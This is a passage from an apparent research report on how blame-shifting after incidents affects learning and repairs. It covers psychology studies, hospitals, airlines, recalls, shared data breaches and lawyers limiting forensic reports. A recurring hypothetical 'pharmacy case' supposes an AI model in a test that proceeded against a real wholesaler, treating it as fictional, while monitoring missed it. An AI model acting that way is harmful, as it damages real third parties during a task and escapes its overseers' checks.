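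Lozano and Laurent (2019), in *The effect of admitting fault versus shifting blame on expectations*, tried to extend the finding. They had 179 people read about a chief executive whose company's website had failed. Some read that he blamed independent contractors, and others that he took full responsibility. Everyone then read about a flood at another company and rated how likely its chief executive was to shift the blame. Unexpectedly, people who had read about the executive who took responsibility rated blame-shifting as more likely (5.14 out of 7) than those who had read about the one who blamed contractors (4.56).

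Lozano and Laurent suggest that people already expect executives to shift blame, and that seeing one accept it reminds them that executives usually don't. This doesn't contradict Fast and Tiedens, because predicting what a stranger will do is different from explaining one's own failure. Lozano and Laurent's work also suggests that one candid company won't quickly change what the public expects of the others.

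A third group read about an executive who said the website's failure was nobody's fault because "technology is hard to predict". They rated him 5.27 out of 7 on how much he was trying to avoid blame and protect his image, compared with 6.28 for the executive who blamed contractors and 2.62 for the one who took responsibility. People might judge the developer in the pharmacy case similarly, since it said nobody could have foreseen what its model did.

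### How much of this applies to companies?

KC and colleagues warn researchers not to treat organizations like people. A hospital can improve after a surgeon's failure even if the surgeon doesn't, because colleagues learn from it or the hospital replaces the surgeon. A company can change a procedure while the manager who caused the problem still blames someone else.

The results can be very different for organizations. Madsen and Desai examined more than 4,600 rocket launches by organizations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. According to the business magazine strategy+business, organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with no recorded failures.

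The contrast with the surgeons may be partly a statistical artifact. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that a standard method in this field finds strong evidence of learning even in simulated data in which nobody learns anything. Any study that infers learning from past failures and later results should therefore be read with caution, especially if it finds a lot of learning.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler found that companies also go through cycles of learning and forgetting (UT Austin, 2016). Whatever a company says after an incident, a repair that is in place six months later may therefore be gone in five years.

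*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews the field under the three headings in its title. The psychological experiments are mostly about motivation. A company's executives have self-esteem to protect, but the company itself doesn't, and its safety engineers may be eager to investigate whatever the executives feel. Blame-shifting could do more damage by removing the opportunity to learn, since even eager and able engineers can't learn from test records that nobody requests.

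### Hospitals, airlines and car makers

The closest evidence about whole organizations is Vinit Desai's study of heart bypass deaths at more than 115 California hospitals. According to Fortune (2015), hospitals improved most where the deaths were spread across many surgeons. At one such hospital, half the surgeons had lost at least one bypass patient within two years. The hospital introduced new protocols, trained its staff and set up committees to find problems, and no bypass patients died the following year.

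Where a few surgeons accounted for the deaths, the death rate did not fall, even after those surgeons left. Desai argues that when failures cluster around a few people, leaders blame them, investigate less thoroughly and make fewer changes to the wider system. Desai says this can happen whether the blame is "accurate or not", so a hospital could correctly blame a bad surgeon and still miss the poor procedures that other surgeons rely on.

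The pattern of deaths is only an indirect sign of whom a hospital blamed. Hospitals with deaths spread across many surgeons may also have had more obvious problems and more room to improve. Still, removing the people who seemed to be the problem didn't help. The same could happen to a developer that replaces its testing contractor but changes nothing else.

Limited attention may also explain why organizations learn narrow lessons. *Driven to Distraction* argues that failures caused by human error use up an organization's limited attention. A company that spends a month discussing the engineer who forgot a check has less time to examine what else went wrong.

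Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They measured learning by whether an airline's accident rate fell, controlling for other accident risks. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes tended to have fewer accidents later. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes lead airlines to investigate more deeply, whereas a simple pattern invites an explanation such as "blame the pilot".

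By this reasoning, shared AI incidents should be unusually instructive, since they involve software, models, people and contracts at once. Investigators lose that advantage if they believe a statement that names one culprit. However, the benefit of varied causes appeared mainly at specialist airlines. Airlines with a broad range of operations learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. Haunschild and Sullivan studied the mix of causes rather than what airlines said in public, so their result supports only the idea that explanations should preserve the complexity of the causes.

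Haunschild and Rhee (2004) came closer to studying denial in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, which compared voluntary and government-ordered recalls by car makers that sold in the United States between 1966 and 1999. Voluntary recalls led to a larger drop in later ordered recalls than ordered recalls did. The researchers suggest that a company forced to act learns only superficially, perhaps fixing the part without asking how the defect got through.

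This roughly fits the idea that companies learn more from problems they admit. But a car maker could also reduce its ordered recalls by getting better at announcing recalls before the government steps in, and its cars might be no safer. Well-run companies may also both volunteer more recalls and build better cars. As with the airlines, the type of company mattered. Specialist car makers learned more from ordered recalls than makers with a broad range did.

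### How investigations narrow

If public blame reduces learning, it probably does so by affecting the investigation, and two studies by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel help explain how. The first, published in 2009, examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual made assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, and all eight treated an accident as the end of a chain of events, or of several chains that join. An investigator who follows one of these manuals will tend to find causes that fit this model, which is another example of Hollnagel's "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find".

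Suppose the contractor's incident form has boxes for equipment, staff and procedures. An honest engineer reports a software defect, a missed check and an unclear checklist. The form has no box for why the model treated a real wholesaler as a fictional company, so the report doesn't mention it. A press release about defective software can have the same effect as a badly designed form, because engineers learn from it what kind of answer their managers expect.

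For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), the same researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from several industries. Besides biases, they found many practical constraints on what investigators recommended. Many investigations stopped at causes that already had an available remedy, a habit The Human Diver also described.

When an incident involves several companies, the one that finds a problem often can't fix it. The contractor may discover that the model ignored clear signs that its target was real, but it can't retrain the model, whereas it can patch its own network that afternoon. An investigator who wants to make achievable recommendations will therefore concentrate on the network, and may put the finding about the model in an appendix that the developer never reads.

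All of this can happen without anyone shifting blame, so even a completely candid company would miss some causes and fail to fix others.

### Why the missing repair matters

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the possible downside of a narrow repair. Suppose a test run causes harm only if the network is open when it should be closed (probability 0.01), the model proceeds against a real target (0.5), and monitoring misses it (0.9). Multiplying these probabilities gives a risk of 0.0045 per run, or about one harmful run in 222.

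The companies agree that the software was to blame and make the network ten times more reliable. The risk falls to 0.00045. A year later, the developer wants to test how the model behaves with internet access and opens the network on purpose, so the first chance becomes 1.

| Situation | Network open | Model proceeds | Monitoring misses it | Risk of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0045 |
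| Network repaired | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| Network repaired, then opened on purpose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Model improved too, network opened on purpose | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

One run with the network open now carries as much risk as 1,000 runs with the repaired network. If the developer had also made the model ten times less likely to proceed, the risk in the open test would be 0.045 instead of 0.45. That is still far too high for a test that could delay people's medicine, so the developer would also need better monitoring.

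Until the open test, the narrow repair looks successful. Incidents fall by 90%, and everyone who blamed the software seems to have been right. As long as the company runs the same kind of test, its safety statistics won't show that a repair is missing. The company may even conclude from them that opening the network is safe.

The multiplication assumes the three failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change how likely the others are. Real failures often have a common cause. A rushed manager might skip the network check and cancel the night shift on the same day. Suppose monitoring normally misses one case in ten. The calculation then gives a risk of 0.0005 before any repair, but if nobody is watching on the nights when the network is open, the true risk is 0.005, ten times as high. The last two rows of the table also assume that a model behaves the same way whether someone opened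 the network deliberately or by mistake.

### When blame and pressure help

Fear of blame may also help organizations learn. People who expect to justify themselves to others sometimes think more carefully, and a company that fears public blame may check its networks more often. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability can improve judgement, but only under fairly demanding conditions. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision.

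Accountability after someone has taken a position tends to produce a better defence of that position. A company that blames its supplier the next afternoon has committed itself before an investigator asks anything, so later questioning may only make it more inventive. KC and colleagues have a similar worry about medicine, where inquiry boards and possible lawsuits may encourage surgeons to explain a mistake away. (Aviation's answer is "just culture", which protects people who report honest mistakes but not reckless ones.)

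Lerner and Tetlock's conditions allow tough questioning, but they suggest that a developer should know what to expect before a test begins, rather than face demands for a culprit after an accident. It should know that informed outsiders will ask how it decided what to monitor, and that a good answer will count in its favour even if something goes wrong.

Pressure can also force a company to make repairs that it says are unnecessary. In 2000 and 2001, Ford and the tire maker Firestone blamed each other for deadly crashes in which the tread came off Firestone tires on Ford Explorers. Ford said the tires were defective, and Firestone said the Explorer was too likely to roll over. In October 2001, the US road safety regulator concluded that additional Firestone tires were defective. Firestone disagreed but recalled about 3.5 million of them. Haunschild and Rhee's results suggest that a company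 learns less from a recall like this than from one it chooses to make, but the recall still gave drivers safer tires.

The quarrel may even have been useful, since each company had a strong motive to look for evidence against the other. If the developer in the pharmacy case had demanded the contractor's maintenance records in response to its statement, the six weeks without a check might have become known sooner.

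Finally, a company may not believe its own statement. Its lawyers can deny fault while its engineers, who know better, rewrite the monitoring system. The denial then misleads the public and perhaps other companies, but the company itself has learned. Fast and Tiedens's results give some reason to doubt that public and private explanations stay so separate, though their participants weren't engineers with access to the logs. Researchers could test this by comparing what companies said after an incident with what they later repaired.

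## What was fixed, and by whom, after data breaches that several companies shared?

Data breaches allow a rough comparison between what companies said publicly and what they later fixed. A single breach often involves several companies, such as a bank and its cloud provider. Their public statements are dated, and regulators, journalists and lawsuits sometimes reveal the later repairs.

Companies blamed one another after four well-documented breaches between 2019 and 2025. In two of them, a supplier blamed its customers: Amazon Web Services in one and Snowflake in the other. If blaming someone else keeps a company from fixing its own part in a breach, neither supplier would have changed its products.

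### Capital One and Amazon Web Services

In March 2019, a former Amazon employee copied the personal data of about 106 million people who held or had applied for Capital One credit cards. The bank kept the data on servers it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

Capital One (2019) announced the theft in July, ten days after confirming it. Its chief executive apologized, and the bank said that a "highly sophisticated individual" had exploited a configuration fault in its own infrastructure and that it had fixed the fault immediately. This was fairly candid for a first statement, but the wording sometimes minimized the harm, as when the bank said that no Social Security numbers had been compromised "other than" about 140,000.

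The bank added that this type of fault was not specific to the cloud. An Amazon spokesperson repeated the remark to reporters and said AWS had "functioned as designed", according to a memo from CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team of the European Union's institutions.

Capital One had made at least two mistakes. It had misconfigured a firewall, and it had given that firewall permission to read far more files than it needed. Security journalist Brian Krebs's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (Krebs on Security, 2019) describes both mistakes and a possible third factor, an AWS service that issues login credentials to customers' servers. The attacker had used the firewall to get credentials from that service. Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, said that the problem was well known and that AWS could reduce it by requiring extra identification with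 each request, as Google did. He acknowledged that the change could break a lot of customers' existing software.

In October, the US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They wrote that Google had protected its customers against this kind of attack since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. CIO Dive reported that they also wrote that a researcher had warned AWS about the weakness in August 2018. AWS called the letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians". AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, had already told Wyden that the attacker could have reached the data in other ways once past the firewall. That may be true, but AWS still had good reason to block this route.

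The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found failures in much more than a firewall. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), Capital One had not assessed the risks effectively before it began moving to the cloud in about 2015. Its internal auditors then missed numerous weaknesses, and its board failed to hold managers accountable for some that the auditors did find. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. A court ordered it to share its forensic report with the people suing it, and that report may contain more detail.

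Capital One fixed the firewall within days and started scanning continuously for the same fault. It repaired its risk management much more slowly, under regulators' orders that lasted two to three years even though it had apologized early. The bank paid an $80 million penalty and agreed to give regulators plans for better risk assessment, controls and audits, ORX News reported. The OCC ended its order in August 2022, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*, and the Federal Reserve Board (2023) ended a separate one in July 2023.

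AWS also changed its product, after denying that its design had contributed to the breach. On November 19, 2019, less than four months after the bank's announcement, it released a new version of the service that issues credentials. AWS's accompanying post, *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, says the new version protects customers who make mistakes such as misconfiguring their firewalls. (SSRF is the technique the attacker used.) In the post, AWS called the old version "fully secure" and did not mention Capital One.

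However, customers had to choose to enforce the new version. In September 2022, nearly three years later, 93% of the AWS servers that the monitoring company Datadog examined still did not enforce it (*State of AWS Security*, 2022). Datadog blamed the lack of secure defaults. In November 2023, AWS began requiring it for servers launched through its quick-start menu, and planned to make the new version the default for all new server types from mid-2024 (*Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default*, 2023). Datadog found that 32% of servers enforced it in 2024 (*State of Cloud Security*) and that about half did a year later (Tafani-Dereeper, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, 2025). These figures come from Datadog's own customers, who may not be typical.

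AWS's denial could explain the four-year wait for a safer default, because a company that calls the old version fully secure has trouble telling customers they must give it up. The risk of breaking customers' software also explains the wait just as well, and Johnson had pointed out that risk before AWS released anything.

It is also unclear what prompted the change. The senators wrote less than a month before the release, and AWS probably needed longer than that to build the new version and prepare it for customers worldwide. AWS may have started the work in response to the breach or after the 2018 warning. PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* noted that the update guarded against the kind of mistake linked to the breach, so a connection is likely but unproven.

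### Okta and Sitel

Okta's software manages logins for thousands of organizations. In January 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the computer of a support engineer at Sitel, a call-centre company that worked for Okta. The hackers could see some of Okta's internal tools, and in March they posted screenshots.

Okta (2022) first said that it had detected an "attempt" to compromise the engineer's account and that its contractor had investigated and contained the matter. In a longer statement on March 22, Okta said that the attempt was unsuccessful, that the service "has not been breached" and that customers did not need to take any corrective action. By the next day, Okta said that the intrusion might have affected up to 366 customers.

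Sitel blamed a legacy network from a company it had acquired, according to The Record's *Okta says two customers breached during January security incident*. Each company had therefore shifted the blame one step further down the supply chain, although Sitel owned the network it blamed.

The dates show failures at both companies. Okta noticed the suspicious activity on January 20 and alerted Sitel. ACA Global's *Okta Concludes Investigation, Determines Only Two Tenants Affected* reports that Sitel's forensic investigators finished on February 28 and delivered their report on March 10. Sitel sent Okta a summary a week later. Okta received the full report on March 22, about nine hours after the screenshots appeared, according to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding January 2022 Compromise*.

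Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, said he was "greatly disappointed" with Sitel, as Cyber Security Hub's *Okta concludes investigation following cyber compromise* reported. Sitel was slow, but Okta had known about the intrusion attempt for two months without telling customers, and had held the summary for five days. Okta soon said that it had "made a mistake" and was "ultimately responsible" for its contractor, according to vpnMentor's *As Lapsus$ Comes Back From Vacation, Sitel Clarifies Position on Data Breach*.

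The final investigation concluded that the hackers had controlled the engineer's computer for 25 minutes and accessed the accounts of only two customers. Okta's first statement was therefore wrong about whether the hackers had got in, but closer to the real harm than the figure of 366. The statement was still unjustified, because Okta made it before completing the checks that would show how little the hackers had done.

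In April, four weeks after the screenshots were posted, Okta announced its fixes. It ended its contract with Sitel, tightened security requirements for other contractors and took control of the devices they used to reach its support tools. It also gave the final forensic report to the customers it had initially thought were affected, and it had already given them logs so they could check its version of events themselves (Okta, 2022). The hackers forced these disclosures by posting the screenshots, and customers then demanded answers.

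Companies often respond by dropping the contractor. BetaNews' *Nearly half of organizations suffer third-party security incidents* (2025) describes a survey in which 49% of organizations breached through a third party's access said they stopped working with the supplier. Dropping a supplier may remove a real weakness, but the hospitals in Desai's study did not improve when the surgeons with the most patient deaths left.

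Okta suffered another breach of customer support in 2023. Intruders used an internal account whose password an Okta employee had saved to a personal Google account. No contractor was involved, so stricter rules for contractors could not have prevented the breach. Okta also underestimated the harm, as it had in 2022. It first said the intruders had taken files belonging to fewer than 1% of its customers, but a few weeks later it said they had also taken the names and email addresses of everyone who used its main support system.

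### Snowflake and its customers

From April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of customers of Snowflake, an American cloud data storage company. They copied the customers' data, threatened to publish it and demanded payment. The campaign affected about 165 organizations, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*.

The first victims to speak pointed to their supplier, Snowflake. Ticketmaster's owner told investors that it had found unauthorized activity in a third party's cloud database, and the bank Santander also mentioned a third-party provider. Snowflake denied that anyone had breached its own systems, as CyberInsider's *Hackers Target Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion* reported.

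Mandiant, the security company that investigated for Snowflake, also concluded that a breach of Snowflake's systems had not caused the attacks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Malicious software on other computers had stolen the passwords, some of them years earlier. The customers had not changed them, and the affected accounts had no multi-factor authentication, meaning a second login step such as a code on a phone (This Week Health's *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*).

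Snowflake had still made the thefts easier. It let customers protect large databases with only a password, and it gave their administrators no simple way to require a second login step for every user. Snowflake also admitted that the criminals had entered a former employee's demo account, which lacked the second step too, though it said the account held no sensitive data. Like the contractor's statement in the pharmacy case, Snowflake's was accurate about someone else's failure but left out one of the company's own decisions.

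Snowflake changed that decision much faster than AWS had. In early June 2024, about a week after disclosing the attacks, it said it was working on a plan to require stronger login controls. On July 9, it let administrators require multi-factor authentication, which became the default for people using accounts created from October. In December, Snowflake announced that it would end password-only logins by November 2025, though it later moved the final stage into 2026.

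Snowflake's June promise links the repair to the breach more strongly than anything AWS published, because Snowflake made it in the same updates in which it denied that its platform had been breached. Snowflake was already under pressure from customers and the press by then. On July 12, AT&T revealed that the criminals had taken call records for nearly all its mobile customers, and two senators then demanded explanations. That publicity came too late to have prompted the July control, but it may have influenced the stricter defaults that followed.

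Snowflake might have changed its defaults eventually without any breach. In May 2024, before Snowflake disclosed the attacks, Microsoft had announced that it would require multi-factor authentication for its cloud service. If more companies had begun requiring it, Snowflake could have justified the change more easily to customers who disliked it.

AWS and Snowflake both blamed customers' settings and then made those settings safer, so neither fits the simple version of the thesis, in which a company that blames others doesn't repair its own product. A supplier has commercial reasons to make such repairs whoever is at fault, because customers who lose data may leave. It can also avoid admitting fault by describing the repair as an extra layer of protection.

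The denial may have harmed customers' decisions more than the supplier's. Someone who manages a few hundred AWS servers and reads that the old version is "fully secure" has little reason to spend a month replacing it. Datadog's figures are consistent with this explanation, but nobody appears to have asked those customers why they waited.

### Drift, Salesloft and Salesforce

In August 2025, attackers stole digital keys from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft. They used the keys to copy records that Drift's customers kept with Salesforce, a much larger software company. Google's investigators estimated that the thefts might affect more than 700 organizations, and 22 had publicly confirmed by early September that they were affected (The Hacker News, 2025).

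Salesloft first said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Salesforce said the thefts did not result from a vulnerability in its core platform. On August 28, Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported that the attackers had also used Drift's connection to email. The investigators told customers to treat every key stored in Drift as potentially stolen.

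The initial statement could therefore have persuaded some customers that they didn't need to do anything. The software company Elastic had received no notice that the incident affected it, but checked anyway. It found that its Salesforce records were safe and that one email account had been exposed through Drift.

Salesloft later traced the attack to its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Attackers had used the account from March to June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the keys. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said a weakness in Drift had not caused the attacks. This may be technically correct, but Drift's customers had trusted Salesloft with their keys and still lost data. Salesloft did not say how the attackers had entered the GitHub account, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, so outsiders could not tell whether it had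 closed the original way in.

Some customers had contributed too, by keeping passwords and keys in the support records that the attackers copied. Cloudflare found 104 of its own keys in the stolen data and replaced them. It could have blamed both Salesloft and Salesforce, but it said it was responsible for the tools it chose and apologized to its customers. It also published a detailed account of what the attackers had done, which other Drift customers could use in their own checks.

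Within weeks, Salesloft took Drift offline, strengthened its systems and had Mandiant verify that Drift was separate from its other products. It had a strong incentive to act, because Salesforce had disabled a connection between their products that many Salesloft customers needed. On September 7, Salesforce restored the connection for Salesloft's products other than Drift. As a business partner, Salesforce put pressure on Salesloft faster than a regulator probably could have, and without first settling who was to blame.

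Repairing Drift did nothing about the keys that other outside apps held to Salesforce customers' records. In November 2025, attackers reached customers' data through apps from another supplier, Gainsight. Salesforce cut off those apps and again said that it had found no sign of a vulnerability in its platform. It may have been right both times, but when outside apps hold keys to hundreds of companies' records, a theft at one supplier can expose them all.

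### What larger studies add

Statistical studies can show whether these cases are typical, though most measure share prices rather than repairs. *Shareholder value implications of service failures in triads* (Modi, Wiles and Mishra, 2015) examined 146 breaches of customer data announced between 2005 and 2010. A company's shareholders lost more when the failure occurred at an outside firm that dealt with its customers, such as a call centre, than at the company itself. Modi and colleagues argue that failures at outside firms cost more to fix because the company has less control over the process that needs repair.

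A larger study found no such difference. Benaroch (2021), in *Third-party induced cyber incidents*, analysed 1,397 incidents from 2000 to 2020, of which 246 came through a third party. Client companies' shares fell about as much after third-party incidents as after the companies' own. The results may differ because Modi and colleagues excluded breaches at suppliers that work behind the scenes, such as data processors.

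Neither study suggests that investors excuse a company because its supplier failed. But both record where the breach happened, not whom the company blamed, so naming the supplier may still help a company with investors.

Benaroch also found that small suppliers' shares fell significantly more, while large suppliers had no discernible loss. If so, the stock market gives a company the size of Amazon little reason to repair a product that contributed to a customer's breach. The pressure has to come from somewhere else, as it did from security experts and senators in 2019. (A single incident may also be too small to show up in a huge company's share price.)

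Only one of these studies, *Understanding the Economic Consequences of Information Security Incidents* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), looks at what companies said. It covers 177 incidents in China. Companies that responded defensively, for example with a denial, lost more of their share value than those that responded in other ways, such as by offering compensation. Their competitors lost less.

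Incidents attributed to bad management also hurt the company's share price more, and its competitors' share prices less, than incidents attributed to technical flaws. Investors may assume that competitors share a technical flaw but not a bad manager. If investors are right, an honest account of the flaw would give competitors reason to check their own systems, while a denial could falsely reassure everyone. This is only one reading of the share prices, and companies may also be more likely to deny the most damaging accusations.

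*The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes a study of large and small American companies from 2022 to 2024. Shares in those that reported significant incidents trailed the market by nearly 5% on average, and the gap lasted a year or more. Badly run companies may have both more incidents and weaker shares, so the incidents may not explain the whole gap.

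None of these studies tests whether companies that blame a supplier have more breaches later, and the subject has received little attention. A review of research on communication after cyber incidents, *A framework for effective corporate communication after cyber security incidents* (2020), found 15 articles that discussed the stock market's reaction and one that discussed the complications of outsourcing.

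Such a study would also face a counting problem. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) explains that some databases record a supplier's breach as one event, while others record one for every client affected. The Drift thefts could therefore appear as a single breach at Salesloft or as more than 700 breaches. A researcher using the first kind of database would find no breach recorded for hundreds of affected customers, including any that had failed to protect their own keys.

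### Statements and repairs compared

The table sets each party's first public position beside its own contribution and what it later changed.

| Party | First position | Its own contribution | Repair and timing | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Apologized for a configuration fault | Poor risk assessment, audit and board oversight | Firewall within days; regulators ended their orders in 2022 and 2023 | Outside researcher's tip, then regulators |
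| AWS | Service worked as designed | A known weakness that rivals had addressed (AWS disputes its importance) | Optional fix in four months; safer defaults from 2023 | Security experts and senators |
| Okta | Service not breached; contractor had contained the matter | Did not warn customers for two months | New rules for contractors four weeks after the screenshots | Hackers' screenshots and customers |
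| Sitel | Blamed an acquired network | Insecure network and slow reporting | Said it had contained the intrusion; gave few details | Okta and the press |
| Snowflake | Own systems not breached | Left the second login step optional | New control in six weeks; default for new accounts in about four months | Customers and the press |
| Snowflake's customers | Several pointed to a third party's database | Old passwords and no second login step | Mostly not public | Thefts and extortion, then Snowflake's new rules |
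| Salesloft | Only the Salesforce connection affected | Intruders in its code account for months | Drift offline and systems strengthened within weeks | Salesforce and Google |
| Salesforce | Core platform not at fault | Outside apps could hold broad access to customers' data | Cut off the affected apps in each incident | Thefts from its customers |

In these cases, blame-shifting does not predict how quickly companies made repairs. Snowflake and AWS took similar positions, yet Snowflake changed its default for new accounts in months and AWS took years. Capital One was the most open about its own fault at the start and had the longest list of repairs under supervision. How easy a repair is and how strong the outside pressure is seem to matter at least as much as a company's first statement.

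Four cases can't establish a general pattern, especially when all four are famous. Journalists and senators rarely pursue small suppliers, so a little-known company that blames its customers may have less reason to fix anything. The public records are also uneven. A bank regulator published findings about Capital One, whereas in the other cases Mandiant was working for clients that included the companies under scrutiny. The US Cyber Safety Review Board covered the Okta intrusion only as part of a wider review of Lapsus$. Companies may have made other fixes privately, and some of the announced fixes may not have worked.

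We also can't know what franker statements would have achieved. If AWS had said in August 2019 that its design had helped the attacker, more customers might have adopted the new version quickly. But its lawyers might have resisted releasing a fix that looked like an admission while Capital One's customers were suing.

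## How do lawyers, insurers and contracts decide what gets written down?

Before a company explains a breach in public, its lawyers have often decided who will investigate and whether anyone will write a report. They do this mainly to keep damaging findings out of court. In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's documents before trial, a process called discovery. Legal privilege is an exception that lets a party withhold communications with its lawyers and work prepared for litigation.

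Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. If the wholesaler in the pharmacy case sued the contractor, it could demand the network logs, which would show that the block was off. It probably couldn't demand a memo in which the contractor's lawyer explained how that happened. But the contractor's engineers need that explanation to repair the network.

### From the hotline to the missing report

The best evidence on this comes from two papers based on the same 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) covers how insurers and lawyers organize the response to a cyberattack, and *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) focuses on the law. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and 5 others, including regulators. The researchers then asked practitioners to correct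 their findings, and dropped one of 12 general statements about the insurance market after an online audience contradicted it.

After an incident, a company with cyber insurance often starts by calling its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically answers. The law firm recommends a forensic company, usually from the insurer's panel, a list of firms whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay. Woods and colleagues found that four law firms held 38% of the law firms' panel relationships in their data, and one of the four worked with 80% of the insurers. Panels have benefits, since insurers negotiate discounts of about 30% and small companies with no plan get experienced help.

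They also make investigators dependent on lawyers for work. One investigator said his firm called the lawyer its client and the breached company its "client's client". Another said upsetting the law firms could devastate his business. Woods and Böhme found in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (2021) that insurers also punish investigators for poor service by withholding future work.

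The law firm, the breached company and the forensic firm then usually sign a three-way contract that describes the investigation as helping the lawyer give legal advice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests such a contract in its guide *Cyber Incident Response*. Lawyers also control who joins discussions. One told the researchers he could skip calls about collecting logs, but had to be present once people discussed how the firewalls were set up. Most lawyers kept strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers, so the engineer who knew the system best might answer a question and then have to leave the call.

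None of the 23 lawyers interviewed about privilege always wanted a final written report, and about half routinely told forensic firms not to write one. One lawyer estimated that he obtained written reports in 75% of cases before a 2020 ruling against Capital One and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that fewer than 5% of cases had a formal report. These are two people's estimates, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

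Lawyers who do want a report often edit it. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days about whether he could call a server vulnerable. Many lawyers preferred spoken recommendations to written ones. One explained that if investigators listed nine repairs and the client made only three, the list could be used against the client after another breach.

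Other organizations learn even less. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. An insurance broker said lawyers showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take photographs. Business partners commonly got brief spoken updates.

Several lawyers said they were more willing to commission a report if attackers had got past good defences than if the client's security had been very poor. The surviving reports therefore under-represent careless companies.

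### The Capital One, Clark Hill and Rutter's rulings

After its 2019 breach, Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which directed an investigation by Mandiant. The investigators sent their report to the lawyers, and it then went to the bank's board, legal department and dozens of technical employees. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report. The bank had not shown that the report would have been much different if nobody had expected a lawsuit. It had also hired Mandiant for similar work before the breach, and had at first paid it from a budget for critical business expenses.

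Five insurers listed the law firm Clark Hill on their panels. When the firm was sued over its own breach, a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2021 that it had wanted its investigators' security expertise rather than legal advice. The investigators' report made recommendations, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

The convenience store chain Rutter's lost a similar argument in Pennsylvania that year. Its contract suggested that its lawyers didn't yet know whether a breach had occurred, which made it harder to argue that they were preparing for a lawsuit. The investigators had also worked alongside Rutter's IT staff and sent their report straight to the company.

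The courts had a sensible reason for these decisions, since a company shouldn't be able to hide an ordinary accident report by sending it to a lawyer first. But they treated recommendations and wide circulation, which make a report useful to engineers, as signs of a business purpose. A lawyer who wants to protect the next report therefore has reason to leave out recommendations and limit who reads it.

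Many lawyers responded by further restricting the circulation of reports, hiring forensic firms that had never worked for the client and writing contracts that emphasized legal advice. Others stopped asking for reports. The Capital One court had suggested using separate teams or contracts for business and legal work, but the lawyers in the study generally considered two investigations too expensive.

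Courts have sometimes ruled for companies. In 2021, the hotel company Marriott kept some of IBM's work confidential because its lawyers had hired IBM to help with a narrow legal problem. Because lawyers can't predict whether a court will let an opponent obtain a report, they may avoid written reports altogether.

### Does the missing report prevent repairs?

The investigators thought companies were often less likely to carry out recommendations that were only spoken. They said IT directors use written findings to get money for repairs and to check progress months later. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses over the phone for a client to block. Most of the lawyers doubted that spoken recommendations were less likely to be carried out, but a sizable minority agreed with the investigators.

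Both groups have an interest in their answers, since forensic firms may use recommendations to sell further services and law firms earn fees by directing investigations. Woods and colleagues present these views as perspectives and did not measure whether companies without reports made fewer repairs or suffered more breaches. The interviews are good evidence that American lawyers limit what investigators write, but weaker evidence that companies repair less as a result.

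The missing report also makes blame-shifting harder to detect. If the contractor's investigators describe the six weeks without a check only in a phone call, it will be hard for anyone to compare their findings with the press statement about faulty software.

### When several companies hold the evidence

Neither study tested how contracts between companies affect the investigation of a shared incident, but the pharmacy case suggests how they might. Suppose the contractor had indemnified the developer, promising to cover the developer's losses from any incident that the contractor's negligence caused. Admitting "We had not checked the block for six weeks" could then make the contractor responsible for the developer's legal bills as well as its own. Its lawyers would have good reason to keep that sentence out of a report.

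A confidentiality clause could stop the engineers from sharing what they found, even if they wanted to. The contractor might learn from the logs that the model had ignored signs that the wholesaler was real. If the contract treated those logs as the developer's secrets, the contractor couldn't warn other companies testing the same model.

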